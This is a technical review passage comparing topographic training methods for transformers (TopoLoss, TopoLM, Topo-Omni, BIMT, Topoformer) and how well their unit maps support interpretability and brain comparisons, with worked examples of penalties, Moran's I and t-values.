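TopoLoss in this form also does not constrain the outgoing weights in the second MLP matrix, so two neighbouring hidden units may respond to the same words and still push the model's prediction in opposite directions. A smooth map of hidden units shows where the model detects a feature, but a reader still has to inspect the second matrix or intervene on the units to learn how the model uses that feature.

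Deb and colleagues chose MLP layers because earlier work describes them as memories for facts about the world and because, they argue, MLP weights are persistent while attention patterns change with every text. They trained GPT-Neo-125M on Wikipedia with τ between 1 and 50, and NanoGPT, which also has 125 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens with τ between 0.5 and 50. In their vision transformer, which classifies images, they applied TopoLoss to the last matrix of each MLP. That matrix's outputs are the coordinates that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so the units in the vision maps differ from those in the language maps.

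### Another penalty with the same name

A second formula also goes by the name TopoLoss. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, add the following penalty when they train a small vision transformer:

penalty = α · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of adjacent units, wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, and α sets the strength. This penalty uses neither blurring nor cosine similarity. Ranka and colleagues credit the method to "Khosla et al.", but their reference list gives the title of the TopoNets paper, which is by Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty and uses the blurred copy. Results from one penalty may not apply to the other.

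The two formulas can disagree even about four weights.

| Weights from one input to four units in a row | Cosine similarity with blurred copy (higher is better) | Sum of squared differences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Halving all weights leaves the cosine similarity between neighbouring units unchanged but divides their squared differences by four. A penalty on squared differences therefore also favours small weights, much as L2 regularisation does, so part of its effect may be unrelated to layout. A control with extra L2 regularisation would help separate the effect of smaller weights from that of layout.

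As the last row shows, both formulas reach their best value when all units have the same weights. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making units redundant, and only the task loss prevents the model from drifting toward uniformity. TopoLM's loss does not reward complete uniformity, because it requires similarity to decrease with distance.

Ranka and colleagues apply the penalty to the output projection of the attention layer in all 12 blocks. They describe the grid in one place as a square that matches the size of an attention head and in another as a 16 × 24 sheet. The second description fits the model's residual stream, which has 384 coordinates.

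### Topo-Omni: one sheet for a whole model

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Topo-Omni, the largest topographic transformer so far. The group, which includes several of the researchers behind TopoLM, used a spatial loss to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing non-topographic model that accepts video, sound and text. They wanted to overcome TopoLM's separate maps and the limited abilities of models trained from scratch.

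Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has a 32-layer vision encoder, a 32-layer audio encoder and a 36-layer language module that combines the encoders' outputs with text. After each of these 100 layers, AlKhamissi and colleagues insert a trainable square matrix W, which multiplies the residual stream vector x to produce an equally long vector of sheet activations, s = Wx. They arrange each layer's activations in a rectangle and stack the rectangles of successive layers into a sheet for each module. The vision and audio sheets lie side by side with the language sheet above them, so every unit in the model has a position in a single plane.

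The spatial loss has the same form as TopoLM's, with 1/(1 + distance) in place of the plain inverse distance. Each training step uses 100 random neighbourhoods and gives the spatial loss a weight of 20. Neighbourhoods can extend across the border between two layers, or between the vision and audio sheets, so the loss also affects which units meet at these borders. For the loss, AlKhamissi and colleagues average the sheet activations over two-second windows of video, the time a brain scanner takes to record one image. The map can therefore miss brief responses to single tokens.

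W starts close to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so at the start of training unit 5 of one layer's sheet is almost the same residual coordinate as unit 5 of the next. The residual stream also carries much of each layer's input through unchanged. A region that continues across many layers may partly reflect this copying. Rathi and colleagues had used shuffling to prevent it. Continuity between layers is one of Topo-Omni's goals, so it is hard to say how much of it the spatial loss produced.

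### Does the computation pass through the sheet?

In Topo-Omni, the sheet is part of the model's main path, not a side branch that only describes its activations. The model computes s = Wx, multiplies s by the pseudo-inverse of W, and passes the result to the next layer. This replaces the direct link between the two layers, so any change to the sheet's activations also changes what the later layers receive.

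Mapping the residual vector to the sheet and back has no effect, however, unless someone changes the sheet activations. W is square and invertible, so its pseudo-inverse is its ordinary inverse, and the next layer receives W⁻¹Wx = x, as it would without the sheet. For example, if the residual vector has coordinates x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the sheet units are s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₂, then the sheet activations are 4 and 1. The inverse recovers x₁ = s₁ − s₂ = 3 and x₂ = s₂ = 1.

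If a researcher switches off one sheet unit by setting s₂ to zero, both original coordinates change, and the next layer receives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0. A Topo-Omni unit is generally a mixture of residual coordinates, so switching it off changes the residual vector along a particular direction. A researcher who knew that direction could make the same change in a model without a sheet. The sheet adds an arrangement in which related directions lie close together.

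If the projection and its inverse always cancel, the task loss does not depend on W, so only the spatial loss shapes the projections. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a control on the task loss alone. Its benchmark scores differ slightly from the original Qwen model's, which suggests that fine-tuning changes at least some of Qwen's own weights. If so, the spatial loss can act on both the projections and the underlying model.

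If the projections alone produced the map, Topo-Omni would compute exactly what the underlying model computes, and it would be no surprise that the map doesn't reduce performance. Training only the projections and freezing everything else would show how much of the map they can produce on their own.

A projection can also make activations smoother, and so lower the spatial loss, without moving related functions together. Suppose the residual coordinates are independent and have equal variance, and W adds to each one a quarter of each adjacent neighbour's value. In a row of such units, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.44 and units two steps apart a correlation of 0.06, because they now share some of their inputs. The inverse matrix removes this mixing before the next layer. Smooth activations alone are therefore weak evidence of functional organisation in Topo-Omni, and the selectivity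 of its clusters matters more.

### Training on the model's own answers

The task loss in Topo-Omni is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues collected 4,364 videos and asked the unmodified Qwen model questions such as what a video shows. Topo-Omni then learned to reproduce these answers while the spatial loss reorganised its activations. Training on these answers moves the model back towards its original behaviour, whereas captions by human annotators would have changed its style.

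This takes far less compute than training a model with 3 billion parameters from scratch, but it preserves only the abilities that the training examples use, and those examples all involve describing videos. If the spatial loss damaged the model's arithmetic, its knowledge of law or its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, the task loss might not show it. The text side also received less spatial training, because the sheet learned from video and sound. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their training set is small for a model of this size, and do not settle whether the same organisation would appear without the original model as an anchor.

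### Smoothness as a substitute for short wiring

Rathi et al. and AlKhamissi et al. both describe smoothness as an easily computed proxy for short wiring. If neurons with similar responses exchange the most signals, placing them next to each other reduces the total length of axon needed. A smooth map would then indicate short wiring, and a loss that rewards smoothness would produce roughly the layout that evolution and development produce by keeping wiring short.

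The argument assumes that similar neurons are the ones connected to each other. Some research builds this assumption into its measures. *Detecting and Quantifying Topography in Neural Maps*, for example, defines wiring length as the length needed to connect all pairs of cells with neighbouring preferences. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation in visual space* cites a result that minimising wiring leads to realistic orientation maps when one imposes connections between neurons with very similar tuning. With other connections, the shortest layout can differ considerably. According to *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, wiring minimisation predicts that a salt-and-pepper layout, like the one in rodents, goes with connections that have no preference for a particular orientation.

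For example, four units might sit in a row with a spacing of 1. Two, V1 and V2, respond to verbs, and the other two, N1 and N2, respond to nouns.

| Connections | Wiring length in the order V1, V2, N1, N2 | Wiring length in the order V1, N1, V2, N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar units: V1 with V2, N1 with N2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Dissimilar units: V1 with N1, V2 with N2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

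The first order is the smooth one. It uses less wire if verb units connect to each other, but twice as much if each verb unit connects to a noun unit, for instance to suppress it.

The assumption is not literally true of a transformer, because units in the same layer have no connections to each other. Units with similar responses may still often receive the same inputs, in which case placing them together near those inputs could shorten the connections. But this requires a defined distance between units in adjacent layers. TopoLM has no such distance, because its sheets are separate and Rathi and colleagues shuffle the positions on each. Its wiring length between layers is therefore undefined, so the loss cannot minimise it even indirectly. Topo-Omni's layers share a sheet, so distances between them can be calculated, but no term in the loss multiplies those distances by connection weights.

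Short wiring does not guarantee smoothness. Suppose two units in the same layer have the same connections with opposite signs. BIMT considers only the absolute values of weights, so its penalty favours placing the units side by side, while TopoLM's loss favours separating them because their activations are opposite. The All-TNNs in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* provide some evidence from vision. These networks connect each unit only to a local part of the layer below and add a loss that favours similar weights in neighbouring units. Without that loss, the same networks did not develop smooth orientation maps or category clusters, although their connections were just as local.

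In *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut obtained clusters of units for different kinds of visual objects by combining an explicit wiring cost with constraints on whether connections excite or inhibit. The signs of the connections help determine whether units with the same inputs respond alike, as the positive starting weights do in the Topoformer.

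Even a perfect substitute for wiring length would not reproduce the layout of a real brain. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths* used a computer search to rearrange the macaque cortical network and the local network of the worm *C. elegans*. All 50 runs for each network found a layout with less total wiring than the real one. The likely benefit of the extra wiring, as the title suggests, is that some long connections let signals reach their destination in fewer steps.

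Nearby units on a TopoLM or Topo-Omni sheet tend to respond to the same inputs, while nearby units in a TopoLoss layer have similar incoming weights. None of these losses discourages strong interactions between distant units. A compact cluster can therefore depend on units anywhere else in the model, so BIMT's diagrams are a better guide to connections.

### The methods compared

The methods differ in which units they place, so a "map of a transformer" can mean several things. The models range from a two-layer network to one with 3 billion parameters, although the largest began as an already trained non-topographic model.

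| Method | Units with coordinates | What the method penalises or restricts | One sheet or many | Largest transformer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT (Liu and colleagues) | Inputs, outputs and the units of every layer, including residual coordinates | Connection length times absolute weight | One shared plane, with a row of units per layer | Two layers, 32-dimensional residual stream |
| Topoformer (Binhuraib and colleagues) | Queries, keys, values and outputs of attention layers | No penalty; pools nearby queries and allows only local connections to the outputs | Separate sheets in each attention layer | 16-layer BERT |
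| TopoLM (Rathi and colleagues) | Outputs of attention and MLP layers | Mismatch between activation correlations and closeness | 24 sheets of 28 × 28, with shuffled positions | 12 blocks, similar to GPT-2 small |
| TopoLoss with blurring (Deb and colleagues) | Hidden MLP units in language models; MLP outputs in the vision transformer | Difference between a weight sheet and its blurred copy | One sheet per treated layer | 125 million parameters (language models) |
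| Squared weight differences (Ranka and colleagues) | Outputs of attention layers | Squared weight differences between adjacent units | One sheet per block | 12-block vision transformer (ViT-S) |
| Topo-Omni (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | Mixtures of residual coordinates after every layer | Mismatch between activation correlations and closeness | One sheet for the whole model | 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |

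## Small tasks with known solutions: what the wiring diagrams show

Wiring diagrams are easier to check for networks trained on small mathematical tasks than for large language models, because nobody fully knows how a large language model computes its answers. If a formula has two outputs that depend on separate inputs, a correct diagram of a network that has learned the formula should have two separate parts. Liu and colleagues tested BIMT, the training method that penalises long connections, mostly on such tasks. All of their networks train on a laptop processor within two hours.

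### Formulas with known parts

Liu and colleagues trained plain multilayer networks on three formulas, with random inputs between −1 and 1.

| Structure of the formula | Formula | What was left after training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄), y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³ | Two parallel modules, one reading only x₂ and x₄, the other only x₁ and x₃ |
| Shared features | y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₁² + x₂², y₃ = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | Three active neurons in one hidden layer, which correspond to the three squares |
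| An intermediate result | y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | One active neuron in one hidden layer, closely correlated with the sum under the root |

In all three cases the diagram has the structure that the formula predicts. So few connections survived that Liu and colleagues could also write out how the networks compute their answers. The units use the activation function σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and one network squares a number roughly as follows:

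x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

This gives 0.98 for x = 1 and 0.83 for x = −1, so it is a crude parabola made from one curved unit and a straight line.

Liu and colleagues ran a stricter check on a toy classification problem, in which the network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Training left six useful hidden neurons. They then set each weight still visible in the diagram to zero, one at a time. Every deletion caused the network to misclassify some points, so the diagram contained no superfluous connections.

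### Addition modulo 59

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 = 11. Earlier researchers had reverse-engineered networks trained on this kind of task and found that the networks arrange the numbers in a ring and add them using trigonometric identities. Liu and colleagues gave each number a trainable vector of 32 coordinates and fed the vectors for each pair of numbers to a network with two hidden layers. They trained the network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

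The trained network looks like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues call A, B and C. The 59 numbers form rings in the coordinates that feed A and B, and a three-dimensional bow tie in those that feed C. The earlier studies needed statistical processing to make the rings visible, but here the rings lie along the network's own coordinates. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the L1 penalty also applies to the number vectors. If so, sparsity makes the rings easy to see, and the positions of the units contribute little.

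The network was 100% accurate with all three modules. Removing A cut its accuracy to 15.25%, removing B to 29.33%, and removing C to 33.67%, all still well above the 1.7% expected from guessing. These results fit better with modules that each supply part of the evidence than with majority voting for error correction, which is Liu and colleagues' comparison. If each module could find the right answer alone, removing one would barely lower accuracy. On a ring of 59 numbers, neighbours are only about 6 degrees apart, so one ring hardly distinguishes the right answer from the numbers next to it. A second ring can arrange the numbers in a different order, and adding the scores from both makes the right answer stand out.

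The diagram also depends on chance, and only its coarser features carry over from one trained network to another. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections between the second hidden layer and the output, although the modules stayed mostly in the same places. With other random seeds, the number of modules varied but was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues treat as support for voting. A pattern of three neurons in the first hidden layer connecting to one in the second recurred across seeds.

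### Permutations of four objects

The 24 ways to rearrange four objects, with the rule for combining them, form a group called S₄. The network receives two rearrangements and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. This can be calculated by multiplying matrices. A representation of the group assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that the product of two matrices is the matrix of the combined rearrangement. S₄ has a representation by the 3 × 3 matrices that describe the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, each of which permutes its four corners.

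After training with BIMT, nine neurons in the input vectors were still active. Since a 3 × 3 matrix has nine entries, Liu and colleagues say this exactly matches an earlier argument that networks learn such tasks through representations.

An appendix to their preprint makes the agreement look much weaker. Liu and colleagues searched for a linear transformation that turns the nine matrix entries into the nine neurons. The best one had an error of 0.56, on a scale where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is no better than setting everything to zero. All 100 random starting points gave the same error. A perfect fit was impossible because one neuron is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, and no linear mixture of the nine matrix entries produces this pattern.

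The neurons do reflect the structure of the group. Most take values close to +1 or −1 on some of the 24 rearrangements and zero on the rest, and Liu and colleagues identify these sets of rearrangements with subgroups and their shifted copies (cosets). They conjecture that the network combines several representations because the combination is sparser than any single one. The diagram correctly showed which neurons to study, but their number suggested the wrong explanation of what they compute.

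### The one transformer

In BIMT's only transformer experiment, the small two-layer model sees one example of a linear relation, x₁ and y₁ = w·x₁, followed by a new number x. It has to predict y = w·x. The factor w changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from the example, which is known as in-context learning. The correct answer is

y = (y₁/x₁)·x

The trained model predicts y well with very few connections. Liu and colleagues examined the active units in Res2, their label for a part of the last block's residual stream. Several correlate with w, but none determines it alone. Units 8 and 9 together carry information about w non-linearly, as does the pair 11 and 19. Earlier work on a similar task had found that transformers encode w linearly.

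Liu and colleagues checked this with correlations and plots, but report no ablations for the transformer. Their evidence does not show that the model calculates w. If w and x₁ are independent and uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, y₁ alone has a correlation of 0.69 with w. Two units that stored only x₁ and y₁ would also determine w non-linearly, since w = y₁/x₁. To test for this, one could give the model examples with the same w but different x₁. Units that encode w would keep their values, while units that store x₁ and y₁ would change. Ablation or activation patching could then show whether the model uses any units that encode w.

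The published diagram cannot answer the question either, because it shows only the last block and omits how that block's attention depends on the earlier one. The final token contains x but not the example, so all information about w has to reach that token through attention.

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the experiment with values of x₁ between −1 and 1. The correct formula divides by x₁, so it has a singularity at zero. Suppose w is 2 and the model's value for y₁ is 0.01 too high. With x₁ = 1 it would infer that w is 2.01, but with x₁ = 0.01 it would infer 3. The trained model predicted well when x₁ was far from zero and badly when it was close. Units 9, 13 and 23 correlated with w this time. In a plot of units 9 and 23, w changes abruptly at the borders between four regions, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence of the singularity.

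The paper describes the data for the main experiment in two ways. In the main text, w ranges from 1 to 3 and x from −1 to 1, while in the appendix x₁ and x range from 1 to 3. Only the appendix's version avoids the singularity, so it is probably correct.

### How much comes from sparsity

A network with few connections is easier to draw and follow, wherever its units are placed. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of layout, Liu and colleagues trained five networks to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. One had no penalty, and one had only L1 regularisation, a sparsity penalty. The other three combined L1 with the distance penalty, the swaps, or both, so neither was tested without L1.

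With L1 alone, the network was reasonably sparse but had no visible modules. Adding either the distance penalty or the swaps made the diagram reasonably readable, and adding both produced the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules. Liu and colleagues also deleted the smallest weights step by step and measured the error. The full method and L1 with the distance penalty gave the best results, ahead of L1 alone. Swapping therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the diagram easier to read.

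The journal version adds a numerical comparison using Newman's modularity, which is the share of connection weight inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were random. The last column below shows how much of BIMT's gain over ordinary training was achieved by L1 alone.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share of gain from L1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 82% |
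| Formula with shared features | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | 78% |
| Formula with an intermediate result | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 74% |
| Two crescents | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | none |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Permutations (S₄) | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 48% |
| In-context regression (transformer) | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | none |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 16% |

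On the formulas and modular addition, most of the gain came from sparsity. In the transformer, L1 made no difference and BIMT nearly doubled the value to 0.161, which was still the lowest of the eight BIMT networks. The values are averages over five runs.

The comparison may overstate the effect of distance. Setting A to zero, as Liu and colleagues suggest for removing the distance penalty, gives every connection the shortest possible length. At the same λ, the distance version therefore also penalises most connections more strongly, and some of its extra modularity could come from this stronger penalty. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Soligo and colleagues used weaker penalties when they left out distances, and compared networks that performed equally well. Distance weighting made these networks less sparse, but swapping made up for this, especially under strong penalties.

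Neither Newman's modularity nor the L1 penalty depends on the order of the units, so training an ordinary sparse network and sorting its units afterwards could also produce a readable picture.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) repeats the five-way comparison on handwritten digits. Nainani used a search program to find the part of each network that detects closed loops, as in an 8 but not a 3. Judging by the reported sparsity figures, this part kept about 14% of the connections in the network without a penalty, 4.5% with L1, 3.7% with L1 and swaps, 1.8% with L1 and distances, and 1.4% with the full method. L1 again accounts for most of the reduction, and distance for most of the rest. Nainani trained only one network per method, and the error bars come from resampling the images, so they don't show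 how much the results would vary between training runs.

Spatial penalties do give each function a location, which sparsity alone can't. In the follow-up paper *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 simple cognitive tasks and grouped the hidden units by the tasks they respond to. They measured how often a unit had no neighbour from its own group, and compared the result with 10,000 random shuffles of the important units. Networks trained with L1 or without a penalty were no more clustered than the shuffled versions, while BIMT's groups were clearly clustered. In the digit network from the first paper, the output units for 1 and 7 were next to each other, presumably because the digits look alike.

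Sparsity alone can make transformers much more interpretable than BIMT's two-layer model suggests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code without giving the units positions. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, uses only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Freezing every node outside the circuits at its average value left performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuits severely damaged it.

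Finding these circuits required a search algorithm, and interpreting each of the three studied closely took a researcher about a day, so a layout might still save time. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* also questions whether the circuits are faithful. It replicates the main results but presents four lines of evidence that the search algorithm finds circuits that the full model does not use in the way they suggest. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

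### Beyond diagrams judged by eye

Liu and colleagues mostly judge readability by looking at the diagrams. These include every connection, but each line's thickness depends on the connection's weight relative to the largest in its layer, and the thinnest lines are invisible. One hundred connections, each with 1% of the largest weight, could together matter as much as the largest one. The written-out calculations make this unlikely for the small formulas and the two crescents, but there is no such check for the transformer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams are only useful for small networks.

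Soligo and colleagues used a program, rather than visual inspection, to group units by their connections and by how their activities correlate. They trained networks to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding moving obstacles, or to reach the correct one of two keys. Horizontal and vertical moves are largely separate problems in these tasks, so one would expect a module for each direction. The program found both modules, and a third in a three-dimensional version.

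To test a module, the researchers set all its parameters to −50, which is meant to disable it. In one network, this reduced vertical moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling the vertical module reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the horizontal module reduced horizontal moves by only 42%. The program had found both modules, so a module it finds may not be the only part of the network that controls that module's function.

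Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play the video game Pong and noticed strong connections from the opponent's position. The network relied on the opponent always following the ball, so it would play badly against one that didn't. Other researchers had already found this flaw in Pong-playing networks, so it is a useful test with a known answer. But the network had only one module and achieved a perfect average score with as few as 37 parameters. At that size, the flaw would probably be visible in any layout.

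These networks are still tiny, and none of them is a transformer. Nainani left transformers to future work, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes BIMT's results as limited to small-scale tasks. No one appears to have published a repeat of the in-context regression experiment or trained a larger transformer with BIMT. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), a 29-million-parameter language model designed for interpretability, cites BIMT but restricts how information flows between parts of the model instead of giving units positions.

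## Selectivity maps in language models and their match to brain recordings

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity while the person reads sentences with its activity while they read strings of invented words. The same comparison works on a language model, and most maps of topographic transformers come from experiments of this kind. Papers often use these maps to claim both that the model is organised like a brain and that people can understand it more easily, but the evidence for the two claims is different.

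### How to make a map

A selectivity map needs two sets of inputs, such as sentences about animals and sentences about objects. Researchers run both sets through the model, record how strongly each unit responds to each sentence, and calculate a t-value for every unit:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses to the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. If a unit's mean response is 1.2 for 40 animal sentences and 0.9 for 40 object sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets, its t-value is 2.7. The researchers then colour the unit's square on the sheet by its t-value, for instance red for positive and blue for negative.

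A t-value measures how certain the difference is, not how large it is. If each set had 160 sentences and the means stayed the same, the t-value would be 5.4, although the unit would be no more selective. A deep red region can therefore consist of units that respond almost as strongly to the other set.

TopoLM has 18,816 units on its 24 sheets, so at the usual 5% significance level about 940 would look selective by chance even if none were. Rathi and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, meant to keep false positives below 5% of the units that pass.

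### Measuring clustering with Moran's I

Moran's I measures whether neighbouring units have similar t-values:

I = (N/W) · Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

N is the number of units, xᵢ is the t-value of unit i, and x̄ is the average t-value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. On TopoLM's sheets, a unit's neighbours are the units that touch it at an edge or a corner, up to eight in total.

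The following examples use a single row of units, in which each unit has at most two neighbours.

| t-values in a row of units | Moran's I |
|---|---|
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | −1 |
| 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.33 |
| four times 2, then four times −2 | 0.71 |
| eight times 2, then eight times −2 | 0.87 |
| eight times 0.2, then eight times −0.2 | 0.87 |

The last three positive patterns all have one red half and one blue half, but Moran's I rises with the number of units, so scores from sheets with different resolutions are hard to compare. The last row has the same score as the one above it, although its t-values are ten times smaller, because the formula divides by the overall variation. A map can therefore be highly clustered even if none of its units is detectably selective.

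### How smoothing raises the score

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each of which contains very many neurons. To imitate this, Rathi and colleagues replace each unit's activation with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' before calculating t-values. They treat adjacent units as 1 mm apart and use a bell-shaped filter with a width of 2 mm, so a direct neighbour counts half as much as the unit itself and a diagonal neighbour a quarter as much.

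Smoothing makes neighbours similar even when the layout is random, because their averages share many of the same units. If all units vary equally and independently, smoothing gives direct neighbours a correlation of 0.70 and diagonal neighbours a correlation of 0.50. The resulting map has a Moran's I of about 0.60.

TopoLM's non-topographic control has exactly this score. Rathi and colleagues compared responses to verbs and nouns, using word pairs from a brain imaging study by Hauptman and others. Moran's I was as follows.

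| Verb-noun map | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-topographic control | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Human cortex (fMRI) | – | 0.96 |

The control's 0.60 is thus what one would expect from a random layout. Smoothing reduces TopoLM's lead over the control from 0.37 to 0.21, but TopoLM is clearly more clustered with or without smoothing.

The brain's score of 0.96 is a poor target for the model. It is based on 32,492 points on the surface of the left hemisphere, while each TopoLM sheet has 784 units, and more points raise the score. It is also based on the average of 22 people, whose clusters do not line up exactly, so averaging blurs the map further. Smoothing makes sense for a comparison with fMRI, but someone who wants to find or switch off particular units needs the unsmoothed score of 0.48.

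### Meaning produces clearer maps than grammar

Binhuraib and colleagues mapped selectivity in the last layer of Topoformer-BERT, their 16-layer model, with eight test suites. Each suite has 76 sentences, 38 of each of two contrasting types. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the sentences for animacy, concreteness and visuomotor meaning, and checked that the two types did not differ significantly in surprisal under GPT-2.

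| Suite | The two types of sentence | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Intactness | Normal word order or scrambled | Strong |
| Animacy | About living things or inanimate objects | Strong |
| Concreteness | About concrete or abstract things | Strong |
| Visuomotor meaning | About seeing or bodily movement | Strong |
| Semantic acceptability | A sunflower, or a peanut, has yellow petals | Weak |
| Agreement | "The authors … are good" or "… is good" | Weak |
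| Licensing | "The authors … hurt themselves" or "… himself" | Weak |
| Garden path | A sentence that invites a misreading, or one that does not | Weak |

The published pictures use different colour scales for the four strong maps and the four weak ones, which makes the weak maps look stronger than they are. The most intense colour stands for a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ in the strong maps and 0.01 in the weak ones.

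Topoformer-BERT's weak maps for grammar may result from how it was tested, so they don't establish that it organises meaning but not grammar. Sentences about animals differ from sentences about ovens in most of their words, while the sentences in each weak pair differ in only one. The researchers average each unit's activations over the whole sentence, which dilutes the effect of a single word. The map for the acceptability suite is also weak, although that suite tests meaning rather than grammar. A fairer comparison would change one word in every suite, or compare activations only at the word that changed.

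A classifier trained to label the sentences from the activations also did poorly on some of these pairs. On the licensing suite it was right only 18% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Binhuraib and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Accuracy probably fell so far below chance because the two sentences in each pair are almost identical but have opposite labels. If the classifier learned that one sentence is correct, it would tend to label the other correct too, which is always wrong.

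Even the strong maps show only small differences between categories. The average activation pattern for animate sentences was highly correlated with the pattern for inanimate ones, as it was in the control and in a widely used sentence model. Units in an "animate" region of Topoformer-BERT still activate for sentences about inanimate objects, such as an oven. The program also classified the sentences about as accurately using the control, so the same information was present without a map.

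### Language clusters in TopoLM

Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM 160 sentences and 160 strings of invented words, each 12 words long, that neuroscientists use to locate the human language areas. To find clusters in the results, they started with the most selective unit on a sheet and repeatedly added the most selective neighbour until no neighbour was significant, then looked for the next cluster. They discarded clusters with fewer than 10 units.

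TopoLM developed several language-selective clusters. The researchers tested them on new inputs: sentences, unconnected words, "Jabberwocky" sentences with invented words in normal grammar, and unconnected invented words. Human language areas respond most to sentences, less to unconnected words and Jabberwocky, and least to unconnected invented words. These areas respond much like one another, and so did most of TopoLM's clusters.

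TopoLM's responses to different types of stimuli only partly matched the order seen in the brain. Its clusters responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or invented words, but no more to sentences than to unconnected real words. The clusters appear to respond mainly to familiar words, whereas the human areas also respond to how words combine. The non-topographic control also failed to match the human pattern, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the underlying transformer rather than the spatial training. This is plausible, but "language-selective" still describes a narrower property in TopoLM than in the brain.

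In the original stimuli, every verb follows "to" and every noun follows "the", so units that detect these two words would look selective for verbs and nouns. This could also have explained the verb-noun map, but the clusters became more distinct when Rathi and colleagues removed both words.

A further test used single words from a study by Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014), with 40 words in each of four categories. In that study, brain regions responded differently to verbs and nouns when the words were concrete, such as "knit" and "rice", but not when they were abstract, such as "heal" and "clue". TopoLM's verb-noun map had a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones. The control's scores were 0.11 and 0.12, respectively.

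This is better evidence than a single high score, because both maps come from the same model and sheets. If the training made every map smooth, the abstract words should have produced a smooth map too. The comparison with the brain is only qualitative, because Rathi and colleagues did not have the fMRI data and TopoLM has no counterpart to the anatomical regions where Moseley and Pulvermüller measured activity. The model matches the brain in showing a clearer difference between verbs and nouns for concrete words, but the match does not extend to the location or size of the clusters.

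### High clustering without selective units

Rathi and colleagues repeated the verb-noun tests on Topoformer-BERT. Before smoothing, its maps were more clustered than TopoLM's for the word pairs and the abstract words, but less clustered for the concrete words.

| Inputs | TopoLM, unsmoothed | Topoformer-BERT, unsmoothed | Topoformer-BERT, smoothed | Significant units in Topoformer-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
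| Word pairs | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 10.61% |
| Concrete words | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 | None |
| Abstract words | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.84 | None |

On the single words, Topoformer-BERT had a Moran's I of about 0.6, although no unit significantly preferred verbs or nouns. Its training makes neighbouring units respond alike, and units whose activations rise and fall together get similar t-values for any division of the words into two groups, even a random one. The map then has smooth red and blue regions that reflect chance differences between the words.

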